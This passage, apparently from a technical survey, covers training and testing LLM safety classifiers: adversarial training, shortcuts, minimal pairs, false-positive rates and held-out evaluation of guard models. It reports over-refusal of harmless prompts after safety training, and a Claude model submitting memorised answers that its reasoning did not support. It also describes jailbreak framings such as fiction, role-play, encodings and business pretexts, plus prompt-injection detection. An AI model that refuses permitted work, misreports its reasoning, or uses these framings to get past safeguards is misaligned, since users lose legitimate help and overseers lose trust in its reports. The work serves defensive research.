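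The medium regime in that theorem depends on an algebraic mistake. Min and colleagues took from Chen and colleagues a formula that gives the feature full weight with the wrong sign when $u$ is less than $\varepsilon$. Minimising their loss actually gives it a weight of zero, as in the example above, because any other weight makes the attacked score negative. With the correct weight, more data always helps in this model while $\varepsilon$ is below the signal, so the medium regime disappears. The correction also halves the gaps that Chen and colleagues calculated, but it doesn't change when the gaps grow or shrink.

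Min and colleagues also found evidence for a medium regime without using that formula. They simulated a classifier that counts errors instead of adding up scores, with both signal and noise set to 1. For attack strengths between 0.7 and 1.0, the error on unattacked data rose and then fell as they added examples. For strengths of 0.5 or less, it fell after the third example, and for strengths greater than the signal, it kept rising.

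They also built a model that makes the harm from extra data easier to picture. At each of many separate locations along a line, a positive and a negative example sit on opposite sides of it. Where there is no training example, the classifier's boundary follows the line and classifies both members of the pair correctly. If the permitted attack is large enough, adding a training example at a location pushes the boundary past the other member of the pair, which is then misclassified. Each newly covered location adds a mistake, so expected error rises with the size of the training set.

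The attack strength at which more data starts to hurt varies a lot. For a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for a wide margin between classes), the loss already rose with more data at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, below the signal of 1 in each feature. In linear regression, more data began to hurt at a strength between 0.6 and 0.8 for one distribution of inputs and between 4 and 7 for another. A developer therefore can't assume that an attack strength that is safe for one dataset will be safe for another.

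### Training for too long

A robust model can also get worse without any new data. Rice and colleagues found that, after a certain point, further adversarial training kept lowering the loss on attacked training images but raised it on attacked test images. They named this *robust overfitting*. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to about 85.5%.

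Stopping training early worked about as well as any other method tested. A basic method stopped at its best point matched a newer and supposedly better one, with errors of 43.2% and 43.4%. The only approach that sometimes beat early stopping added extra unlabelled images to the training data, though its results varied widely during training.

Robust overfitting isn't inevitable in theory. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that some networks can fit their attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked data, provided the classes are well separated and the attacks are not too large. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of result to a small version of the architecture behind many current models. It again finds three ranges of attack size,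 from attacks that barely alter training to attacks so large that the guarantee fails. A proof that good solutions exist doesn't mean that training will find one, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust generalisation as a persistent challenge.

If a safeguard gets worse after a developer adds examples and also trains for more steps, the cause may be the extra steps rather than the extra examples. Developers comparing dataset sizes could separate the two explanations by saving the model at regular intervals and testing each saved copy on attacks kept out of training.

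### What strength means for text

Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into the min-max formula because an attacker can rewrite a request completely or put it inside a story, and no single number limits how much the text may change. Researchers have used several substitutes for $\varepsilon$.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used length. They studied attacks that append an optimised string of tokens (word fragments) to a harmful request, and trained models with the objective

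$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the model refuses attacked requests, and the second is low when it gives normal answers to normal requests. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. In tests on five open models, training on strings of 20 tokens cut the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. A theoretical analysis of a simplified transformer suggests that the training length only has to grow with the square root of the attack length, so an attack four times as long requires training strings twice as long. For this family of attacks, a developer can get some protection against the strongest version without training on it.

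Another approach is to perturb the numbers a model uses to represent each token, for which a limit like $\varepsilon$ makes sense again. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on error for this kind of training. This bound and the one from Fu and colleagues don't conflict with the theorems from 2020, because the bounds concern performance under attack and the theorems concern performance on unattacked data.

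The one-feature example shows that the usefulness term in Fu and colleagues' objective can make a large difference. Giving weight $\alpha$ to the attacked score and $1-\alpha$ to the unattacked score changes the total to $wu - \alpha\varepsilon|w|$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, attacks of 1.5 have the same effect on training as attacks of 0.75, which is below the signal. The expected unattacked scores become 0.36, 0.69 and 0.84 at 1, 16 and 64 examples, so more data helps again. Language models are far more complicated, but the pessimistic theorems do not cover a developer who trains on ordinary requests as well as attacks.

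### Evidence from language models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) made the most systematic comparison of attack strengths for text in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied models that score text instead of writing it, including reward models, which rate answers during the training of an assistant. They trained each model at three attack strengths, mostly by changing the weight of attacked text in the loss.

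Stronger training on small edits, such as swapped characters or words, made all the models harder to fool with edits, but it did not reliably protect them against inserted text. For models that rank search results, attacks that inserted unrelated sentences even succeeded slightly more often when training on simple edits was stronger.

Training on a combination of several kinds of attack at medium strength made reward models harder to exploit. An attacker needed 276 editing steps on average, up from 98, with each failed attack counted as 512 steps. The loss on unattacked text also improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177. At high strength, the combined training made that loss worse than with no adversarial training. Even so, assistants trained with the high-strength reward model did about as well in comparisons as those trained with the medium-strength one, and better than those trained with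 an ordinary reward model. A small loss of accuracy on unattacked text can be worth accepting if the model will face constant attempts to exploit it.

A text counterpart to the strong regime would require attacks so well disguised that they overlap with harmless requests. Suppose most of the attacks in a training set are harmful requests presented as fiction, and they read much like requests from novelists. A fictional setting would then be a poor indicator of whether a request is harmless, and each additional example would push the safeguard toward refusing fiction in general.

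Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report what looks like an example of this in *CHASE*. They trained one model to rewrite harmful requests until Llama-3.1-8B answered them, then trained the Llama model to refuse about 800 successful rewrites. The Llama model's training data also included plain harmful requests and, in the final stage, ordinary questions with helpful answers. On five attack methods left out of training, the average harmfulness of its answers fell from 0.479 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary prompts.

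The trained model did much worse on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It answered 44% of the 250 safe prompts, and only 2 of the 25 that involved safe contexts such as games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the attacking model, which had converged on fictional and role-play framings. They accept that the trained model responds to a request's framing instead of its intent, but argue that this is partly justified because so many real jailbreaks use the same framings.

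These XSTest figures describe the model after training, so they don't show how much of the refusal the training caused. The comparison with the strong regime is also only an analogy, because Markasserithodi and colleagues did not vary the number of rewrites while holding the attacker's strength fixed. By the third round of repeating the cycle, harmfulness had fallen by 76%, but each round changed both the attacker and the training examples.

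There are good reasons to expect language models to avoid the worst case. The classifier in the one-feature example has no other feature to use once it stops relying on $x$. A language model can ignore the fictional setting and judge the request inside it, which is what the matched pairs in Wu and Wei's probe experiment were designed to teach. The theorems also let the attacker disguise examples of both classes, but real attackers have little reason to disguise harmless requests as harmful ones. The danger is greatest when the text of a request doesn't reveal the user's intent. For such requests, a classifier that also reads the answer has more information, and training the request classifier on more of them will probably block more harmless users than attackers.

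A small experiment would show whether more attack data weakens a particular safeguard. The developer trains four versions of it, using half or all of the attack data at each of two attack strengths, and keeps the ordinary data and the number of training steps the same. The developer then tests each version on new attacks and on harmless requests that use the same framings. If using all of the attack data instead of half raises false positives only at the higher strength, the developer should weaken the attacks, or remove those that a careful reader can't tell from harmless requests, before collecting more.

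## Balancing harmful examples with harmless ones

A safeguard learns to recognize harm from the differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. If the harmful examples are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones are mostly recipes and homework, a classifier can label most of them correctly by flagging any mention of weapons. The mention of weapons is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a request harmful. Adding more harmful examples about weapons reinforces the shortcut, which becomes less useful only when harmless examples mention weapons too.

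### How shortcuts form

A classifier that only counts words shows the mechanism. It gives each word $j$ a weight $w_j$, adds up the weights of the words in a request, and converts the total into a probability of harm, $p$. Training moves each weight in the direction opposite to the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_j} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_{ij}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in example $i$. If all weights start at zero, every $p_i$ starts at 0.5. Each harmful request that contains the word "shoot" then pushes its weight up by 0.5, and each harmless one, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo, pushes it down by 0.5.

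| Training data | Initial upward push on "shoot" |
|---|---|
| 90 harmful and 10 harmless requests with the word | 40 |
| The same, plus 100 harmful requests with the word | 90 |
| The same as the first row, plus 80 harmless requests with the word | 0 |
| The same as the first row, plus 10,000 harmless requests about gardening | 40 |

The gardening requests have no direct effect because $x_{ij}$ is zero for all of them. A developer can therefore have far more harmless examples than harmful ones and still train a classifier that reacts to single words.

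According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, training a language model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse other prompts that produce similar training updates. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, this over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts) appeared early in fine-tuning.

This helps explain why Wu and Wei found many public safety datasets too easy. A word counter could often predict the labels, and their probe could learn them from as few as 32 examples. The probe may have relied on vocabulary, which is sometimes real evidence of harm, or the model may already represent harm so clearly that 32 labels are enough to locate it. A high score on such a dataset can't show which explanation is right.

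If every role-play wrapper or encoded message in the training data surrounds a harmful request, the classifier can also learn to block role-play and encodings themselves. Sharma and colleagues deliberately trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the message, because a separate answer classifier may be unable to read a coded answer. The request classifier will therefore block some people who use ciphers harmlessly.

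A classifier may inherit a shortcut from the model it is built on, such as treating a whole topic as harmful. Sharma and colleagues got better results building classifiers from a base model than from one with safety training. They suggest that safety training can teach a model to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas their classifier needed to make a finer distinction. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained only to be helpful also gave worse results than the base model.

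### Removing the shortcut with minimal pairs

Wu and Wei used *minimal pairs*, which are near-identical texts with opposite labels. In the word-counting example, if a word appears once in both texts of a pair, the two texts push its weight equally in opposite directions at the start of training. Only the weights of words that differ between the texts can change, so the classifier has to learn from those words.

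Wu and Wei built 522,671 such pairs for plain harmful requests. The AI model Claude rewrote each request from a public red-teaming dataset to sound more natural and wrote a harmless version that kept as many of its words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request is about holding a worker to a debt she can never repay, and the harmless one is about helping her out of it. The median pair differs by seven words.

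Even then, the pairs contained shortcuts. Claude tended to put "never" in harmful requests and "own" in harmless ones. Wu and Wei ran a program that recounted such words every minute and told Claude to use them on the other side in later pairs. By the end, "never" still appeared only in the harmful text in 13,896 more pairs than only in the harmless text. "Own" appeared only in the harmless text in 14,815 more pairs than only in the harmful text. A round of edits reduced these imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988, or a little over 1% of all pairs.

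Their program also screened for more obvious clues by rejecting harmful requests that contained words such as "illegal" or "scam" and harmless ones with phrases about avoiding detection. In the jailbreak dataset, where both requests share a wrapper, they ended both conversations with the same refusal so that the reply couldn't reveal the label.

Removing these clues made the task much harder. On plain requests, the large probe on the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 920 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90, whereas 32 labels had been enough on half of the public datasets. This suggests that the public datasets were easy partly because of their wording, but the comparison isn't controlled because the datasets cover different kinds of harm. Minimal pairs also contain only close calls, while real traffic includes many requests that are easy to classify, so a score on minimal pairs will tend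 to understate how well a safeguard separates ordinary requests from harmful ones.

The method depends on the twins being harmless. When a model judged each request on its own, it flagged a possibly wrong label in 5.26% of pairs. Most of these pairs were flagged because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and only a few because the twin seemed harmful. Wu and Wei kept all of them. A developer with a smaller dataset could have people check the flagged pairs instead.

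### What harmless data adds to Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested how much harmless training data contributes to detecting attacks. They retrained their chemical-weapons classifiers without the synthetic text generated from their list of harmless categories, but kept a fixed pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers. Including the synthetic text improved robustness by more than 40%.

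Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks by letting the developer lower the threshold. In the earlier example of nine scored requests, the jailbreaks scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the highest-scoring harmless request scored 0.7. A developer who will accept no false positives has to set the threshold above 0.7, which blocks two of the jailbreaks. If better harmless data lowers that request's score to 0.4 and leaves the jailbreak scores unchanged, the developer can move the threshold to 0.5 and block three.

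The list of harmless categories falls into three groups:

- **Harmless chemistry** includes household products, cooking and school laboratory work. It teaches the classifier not to block the whole subject.
- **Harmful requests outside chemistry** include fraud and computer hacking. They count as harmless here because this classifier has only one job, and other safeguards have to deal with them.
- **Harmless requests outside chemistry** include writing advice and lesson plans. A few reuse the vocabulary of the harmful categories, such as purifying natural gas or developing a release system for a computer program.

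Removing any of the three groups made the classifiers worse, especially the answer classifier. No single group mattered most for both classifiers. Anyone who reuses a dataset for a different safeguard may have to relabel the second group, because a request about fraud should be labeled harmful for a general safeguard but harmless for a chemical-weapons classifier.

In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by checking which harmless topics a classifier blocked too often, adding those topics to the list and retraining the classifier. Developers can generate the new training data from a written category, so they can fix false positives without collecting users' private conversations.

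Examples close to the boundary can also do damage if they are wrongly labelled harmless. This is why Sharma and colleagues stopped using their automated red-teaming data after the prototype. Suppose a training set contains 100 harmful requests that the classifier can't tell apart, and 30 of them are labelled harmless. The score that minimises the standard loss for this group is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier would let all 100 through.

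The case for minimal pairs, which are as close to the boundary as their writers can make them, probably still holds because their labels are more reliable. Wu and Wei's writing instructions required each twin to be harmless when read on its own, and the later check flagged few of the twins. The automated system produced examples that it labeled benign but that were close to what the constitution prohibits. A developer who lacks the resources to check labels near the boundary is safer using harmless examples that share words or formatting with attacks but are clearly about something else.

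### When more refusal examples cause over-refusal

In refusal training, shortcuts show up as over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless prompts. Bianchi and colleagues showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that adding pairs of toxic prompts and safe refusals to ordinary training could make a model much safer without harming its general ability. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, resisted more than 90% of attacks after safety training, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%.

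Kim and Kim measured how this drawback changes with the number of safety examples. They trained base models on 256 to 2,048 examples from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* dataset. The target answers came in three versions: a bare refusal, a refusal followed by reasons, and the reasons without a stated refusal. The table shows the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Safety examples | Bare refusal | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
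|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With bare refusals, going from 512 to 2,048 examples halved the share of safe prompts that the model answered. On both tests of plain harmful requests, the model's compliance was already between 0% and 1% at 512 examples and stayed in that range. The extra examples could still have helped against jailbreaks, which these two tests don't cover.

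The wording of the target answers mattered more than the number of examples. Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal phrase encourages a model to connect alarming words with refusing, while an explanation has to address what the request is about. Two further results with 256 examples fit this account. Moving the refusal from the beginning to the end of the answer raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 60%. Models trained only on reasons answered 80% of safe prompts if those reasons named the requested act, and 66% if they referred vaguely to "this request".

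The reasons-only method did not fully keep the other models Kim and Kim tested from refusing safe prompts. As the safety data grew from 256 to 2,048 examples, the share of safe prompts answered fell from 65% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68% to 60% for Gemma-2-9B. The method was also slightly less safe in one test, where Llama complied with 6% of harmful requests after training on 256 reasons-only examples and 2% after training on 256 refusals with reasons. On jailbreak-style tests, the two versions did about equally well.

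These experiments overstate how often commercial models refuse. Kim and Kim trained base models on small datasets, and their judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer. Under the same judge, the publicly released assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of the safe prompts.

The mix of data may also explain some of the decline. Kim and Kim's main experiments used 1,024 ordinary examples. If that number stayed fixed, safety examples rose from 20% to 67% of the data as more were added. *FalseReject* (2025), which introduces a dataset for reducing over-refusal, uses 1,300 safety examples and 12,000 ordinary ones, a safety share of about 10%. A developer who adds safety data could also add ordinary data, then test whether over-refusal still rises.

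### Which harmless examples reduce over-refusal

The most extreme case of over-refusal comes from training on refusals alone. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to refuse to write manipulative political content but still answer factual questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of harmful political requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

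The model learned to refuse requests far beyond political manipulation, which made it safer on unrelated harmful requests but much less useful on harmless ones. The general safety tests alone would have suggested a great success because they didn't measure this loss of usefulness.

Adding harmless data changed how often the model refused safe prompts. In separate runs, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general harmless requests with answers. When the answers came from an outside dataset, the model refused 15% of the safe XSTest prompts. When the model wrote the answers itself and a guard model checked them, it refused 5%, but unsafe answers rose modestly. The outside answers may have pulled the model away from its usual style, but the checking could also explain the difference.

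López-Ávila and colleagues achieved a more targeted improvement by adding 4,986 harmless counterparts of the harmful political requests. They tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmless and harmful requests. Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model therefore answered about 443 more harmless requests and refused 64 fewer harmful ones. That trade would be easy to accept for political slogans but much harder to accept for instructions to make a nerve agent.

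*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports using harmless examples that resemble the harmful data. It treats cues shared by harmful training requests and harmless ones as triggers for refusal, and trains the model to answer harmless requests built around those cues. When these harmless requests resembled the harmful data less closely, the model refused more harmless prompts, though attacks also succeeded less often. The result in the gardening row of the word-counting table has the same cause, since a model can't learn to ignore a cue from harmless text that doesn't contain it.

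The evidence from *Safety for Whom?* covers one topic and comes mostly from one model. López-Ávila and colleagues also had not fully checked whether the training data contained near-copies of test requests, which could make the improvement on pairs look larger than it is. Still, the experiment measures refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, and a developer needs both figures to tell a more accurate safeguard from one that just refuses less.

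### What a small false-positive rate means in practice

The refusal rates of Anthropic's classifiers fell sharply in about a year. The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of traffic. An improved version for a similar range of weapons let fewer attacks through and had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Another version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The final system refused 0.05% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues tested it on a month of real traffic ending on January 1, 2026.

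Harmless training data accounts for only part of the improvement, since the developers changed much else at the same time, including the thresholds. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Much of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% may therefore come from stricter thresholds or different traffic rather than the new design.

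Even a rate below 1% can produce far more false alarms than correct detections, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a system receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and detects 95% of the harmful ones. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

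The next table treats each reported refusal or flag rate as a false-positive rate. This slightly overstates the false alarms, because some of the flagged traffic may have been harmful.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 95 | 440,000 | 0.02% |
| 1.74% | 95 | 17,400 | 0.5% |
| 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

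Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about five of every six flags are mistakes. Suppose that more harmful training examples raise detection from 95% to 99% but also raise the false-positive rate to 0.10%. The system would catch four more harmful requests and block about 500 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile for a chemical-weapons safeguard, but it would not be for a filter against rude jokes.

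A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers another check. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage. Users notice only the few requests that the second stage also flags, so the developer can make the first stage sensitive without annoying many people.

Measuring rates this low takes a lot of harmless data too. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain two or three flags on average, too few for a reliable estimate, while a sample of 100,000 would contain about 50. XSTest can't replace such a sample. It has only 250 safe prompts, so a single refusal counts as 0.4%, and its prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic.

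An average can also hide a burden on one group of users. On chemistry conversations from a public chat dataset, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests beyond those the assistant already refused, about nine times the increase for general traffic. At that rate, someone who asks 30 such questions a week would lose about one answer. The classifiers also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

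At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers generally produced fewer of these false positives, which suggests that some of them come from a limited ability to interpret the chemistry. More examples of advanced but legitimate chemistry might also help, if someone who knows the subject checks the labels. A developer should report false positives separately for the people who work closest to the prohibited topic, because they will be the first to stop using the system.

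## Testing whether a safeguard has learned harm or memorised known attacks

Most decisions about training data depend on whether a test score improved. But if the test attacks closely resemble the training attacks, a safeguard that has memorised familiar phrases can score as well as one that recognises harm. The three tests below differ in how unfamiliar their attacks are to the safeguard.

| Test | How it works | What it can miss |
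|---|---|---|
| *Random split* | The developer trains on a random share of the records and tests on the rest | Failure on attacks unlike those in the collection |
| *Held-out family test* | The developer keeps every example of one attack family out of training and tests on that family | Attacks that someone designs after studying the safeguard |
| *Adaptive red teaming* | People attack the safeguard, see what it blocks and change their approach | Weaknesses that take more time or skill to find than the testers had |

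### How a random split hides overfitting

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 jailbreaks, 100 reworded copies from each of ten attack families, and compares two classifiers. Classifier A catches only jailbreaks containing the typical phrases it memorised from each family in its training data. Classifier B responds to the underlying request and catches 90% of jailbreaks from any family.

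| Test | Caught by classifier A | Caught by classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 200 test jailbreaks | 200 (100%) | 180 (90%) |
| One family held out, 100 test jailbreaks | 0 (0%) | 90 (90%) |

A random split leaves about 80 copies from every family in the training set, so each test jailbreak has dozens of close relatives there, and the worse classifier scores higher. Collecting another 1,000 copies from the same ten families would not change either percentage in the first row. It would only give the developer a more precise estimate of how well each classifier detects families it was trained on, rather than new ones.

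Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found a similar pattern in a real classifier. The dataset contains 5,441 synthetic prompts, about half of which include an instruction meant to hijack an application. The classifier made no mistakes on a random tenth of the training pool, but about 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when Akhi kept three types of attack out of training. Flagging every prompt would have scored 66.0%, the share of test prompts that were attacks.

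More of the same data did not help. Training on a quarter of the examples gave 76.2%, which differs from the full-set result by no more than the normal variation between runs. The classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on and 88% of one unfamiliar type, but only 18% of attacks that used encoded text. If Akhi had held out only the easier type, the classifier would have looked much better, which is a good reason to hold out several types in turn.

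Akhi then moved 24 examples of the two main missing types into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining examples and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, so by this measure the 24 examples helped more than thousands of familiar ones. Adding 48 or 120 examples instead did no better.

However, none of the harmless prompts in that measure contained encoded text. Akhi wrote 50 that did. The classifier correctly allowed 92.0% of them before it was fine-tuned on the 24 examples and 9.3% afterwards. Its detection of harmful encoded prompts rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but mostly because it had learned to block encodings. Fine-tuning on successful attacks can therefore fix the failure that a developer measures while creating another, so a held-out family test needs harmless examples in the same format as the attacks.

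### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin (2026) ran a related test on probes in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combining 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary text and training repeatedly with a different dataset left out each time. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Across four models, the difference ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. The official test sets included with some of the datasets gave 0.997, so they were no better than random splits at revealing this drop.

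Public datasets make this kind of overfitting easy. Six of Fomin's datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising a text's source was enough to label it correctly. A classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time from the model's internal features. Fomin does not attribute the whole gap to such shortcuts, because removing 14 suspicious features barely changed the AUROC. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better also failed to close the gap.

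The probe also wrongly flagged 17.4% of messages from a collection of harmless company e-mails when that collection was left out of its training data, compared with 0.8% when other messages from the collection were included. Results varied unpredictably between models. When one attack dataset was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

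Holding out a dataset does not always hold out an attack family, because another dataset can contain the same jailbreak. Developers should group records by the idea behind the attack rather than by source, and remove close copies that appear on both sides of the training-test split. They should also set the blocking threshold before looking at the held-out results. Otherwise they can pick a threshold that suits the new attacks, which they could not do in real use.

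### How many test examples a developer needs

Suppose a safeguard catches a share $p_1$ of familiar attacks and $p_2$ of new ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

examples of each kind.

| Familiar attacks caught | New attacks caught | Examples needed of each kind |
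|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% | 90% | 430 |
| 95% | 85% | 140 |
| 95% | 75% | 50 |

Large gaps are cheap to find. A small gap can take more new attacks than most teams could write.

The formula assumes independent examples. Fifty rewordings of one jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry much less information than fifty separate ideas. If $m$ test prompts share each template and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth about

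$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 500 prompts, 50 per template and a correlation of 0.3, the developer effectively has 32. In a held-out family test, adding families usually helps more than adding prompts to each family.

A test set also becomes less reliable when developers reuse it to choose between versions of a safeguard. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that each catch half of all new attacks, and keeps the one that scores best on 145 prompts. If the versions make unrelated errors, luck alone will raise the best score to about 58% on average. The developer should save some attack families for a final test and not use them to choose between versions.

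If a safeguard fails on a share $p$ of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate of $p \approx 3/n$, so a developer who sees no failures in 300 attempts can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts with no failures, and 0.01% takes 30,000. If one failure occurs, a limit of 0.1% takes about 4,700 attempts.

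The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. If a method fails for 29,999 people out of 30,000, an attacker can still have better odds than one in 30,000 by reusing the version that worked.

### Ten guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* gives a striking example of a gap between accuracy on public prompts and accuracy on new ones. In November 2025, Young tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The table shows accuracy, which counts both harmful prompts that a model flagged and harmless ones that it allowed.

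| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
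| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Young's breakdown leaves out the tenth model, a community version of LlamaGuard that had the lowest overall accuracy, 38.0%.

Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points either way for the 145 new prompts. A 57-point drop could not plausibly be due to chance, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point drop could be. The study therefore can't show that this model did any worse on the new prompts, or that it generalises better than LlamaGuard-3-1B.

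The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which was about 38% in the public set and 7% in the new one, so a model that allows nearly everything would do better on the public set even if it had memorised nothing. Estimates from Young's totals suggest that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its drop is not just a result of the different mix.

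For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the same calculation gives about 50% on the public prompts and between 46% and 53% on the new ones, so its 6.5-point drop may come entirely from the different mix. Young suggests that this model could be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. It caught more of the new attacks, but it also failed to clear about a third of harmless prompts. Its consistency is of little use because it misses about half of the harmful prompts from either source.

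Some of the errors occurred because the model replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead of giving a verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Some of these replies contained the harmful material that the model was supposed to block. An accuracy figure combines this failure with misjudgements of harm, although the two need different fixes.

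Many of Young's new prompts also present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, whereas public prompts tend to state it openly. Across the ten models, 96.8% of judgements on the business-framed prompts were wrong, although there were only 28 such prompts. Young chose framings that seemed likely to succeed, so the result is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of performance on typical new attacks.

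Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but some doubt about them remains. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks for access information. Whether the request is harmful depends on whether the claim is true, which a guard model can't tell from the text.

### Memorised prompts or harder ones

Young suggests that the gap may be due to *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Röttger and colleagues found that more than half of the open safety datasets published in 2024 took entries from older ones, so contamination can easily happen by accident. Young did not have the guard models' training data and accepts that the gap could instead come from differences in style or difficulty.

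A third set of prompts, newly written to match the public ones in style and difficulty, could help separate these explanations. Qwen3Guard scored 91% on the public prompts and 34% on Young's. If it scored 88% on the new set, style and difficulty would explain most of the drop, whereas if it scored 50%, memorisation would explain most of it. A developer with access to the training data can also search it for close copies of test prompts and report the score with those prompts excluded.

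Young also tested five of the guard models with seven sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, which Young interprets as a sign that it understands harm. But the same model had the largest drop on new prompts, so consistent accuracy across instructions is weak evidence of how a model will handle new attacks.

Language models sometimes recognise individual items from training. On about 1% of a set of science and mathematics training questions, partly trained versions of Claude Opus 4.5 gave final answers that their written reasoning did not support. In a typical case, the model confidently reached one answer and then submitted another. Anthropic suggests in its system card that the model most likely recognised the question and gave the answer it had learned. Developers could look for the same mismatch between reasoning and verdict in guard models that write out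 their reasoning.

### People who adapt to the safeguard

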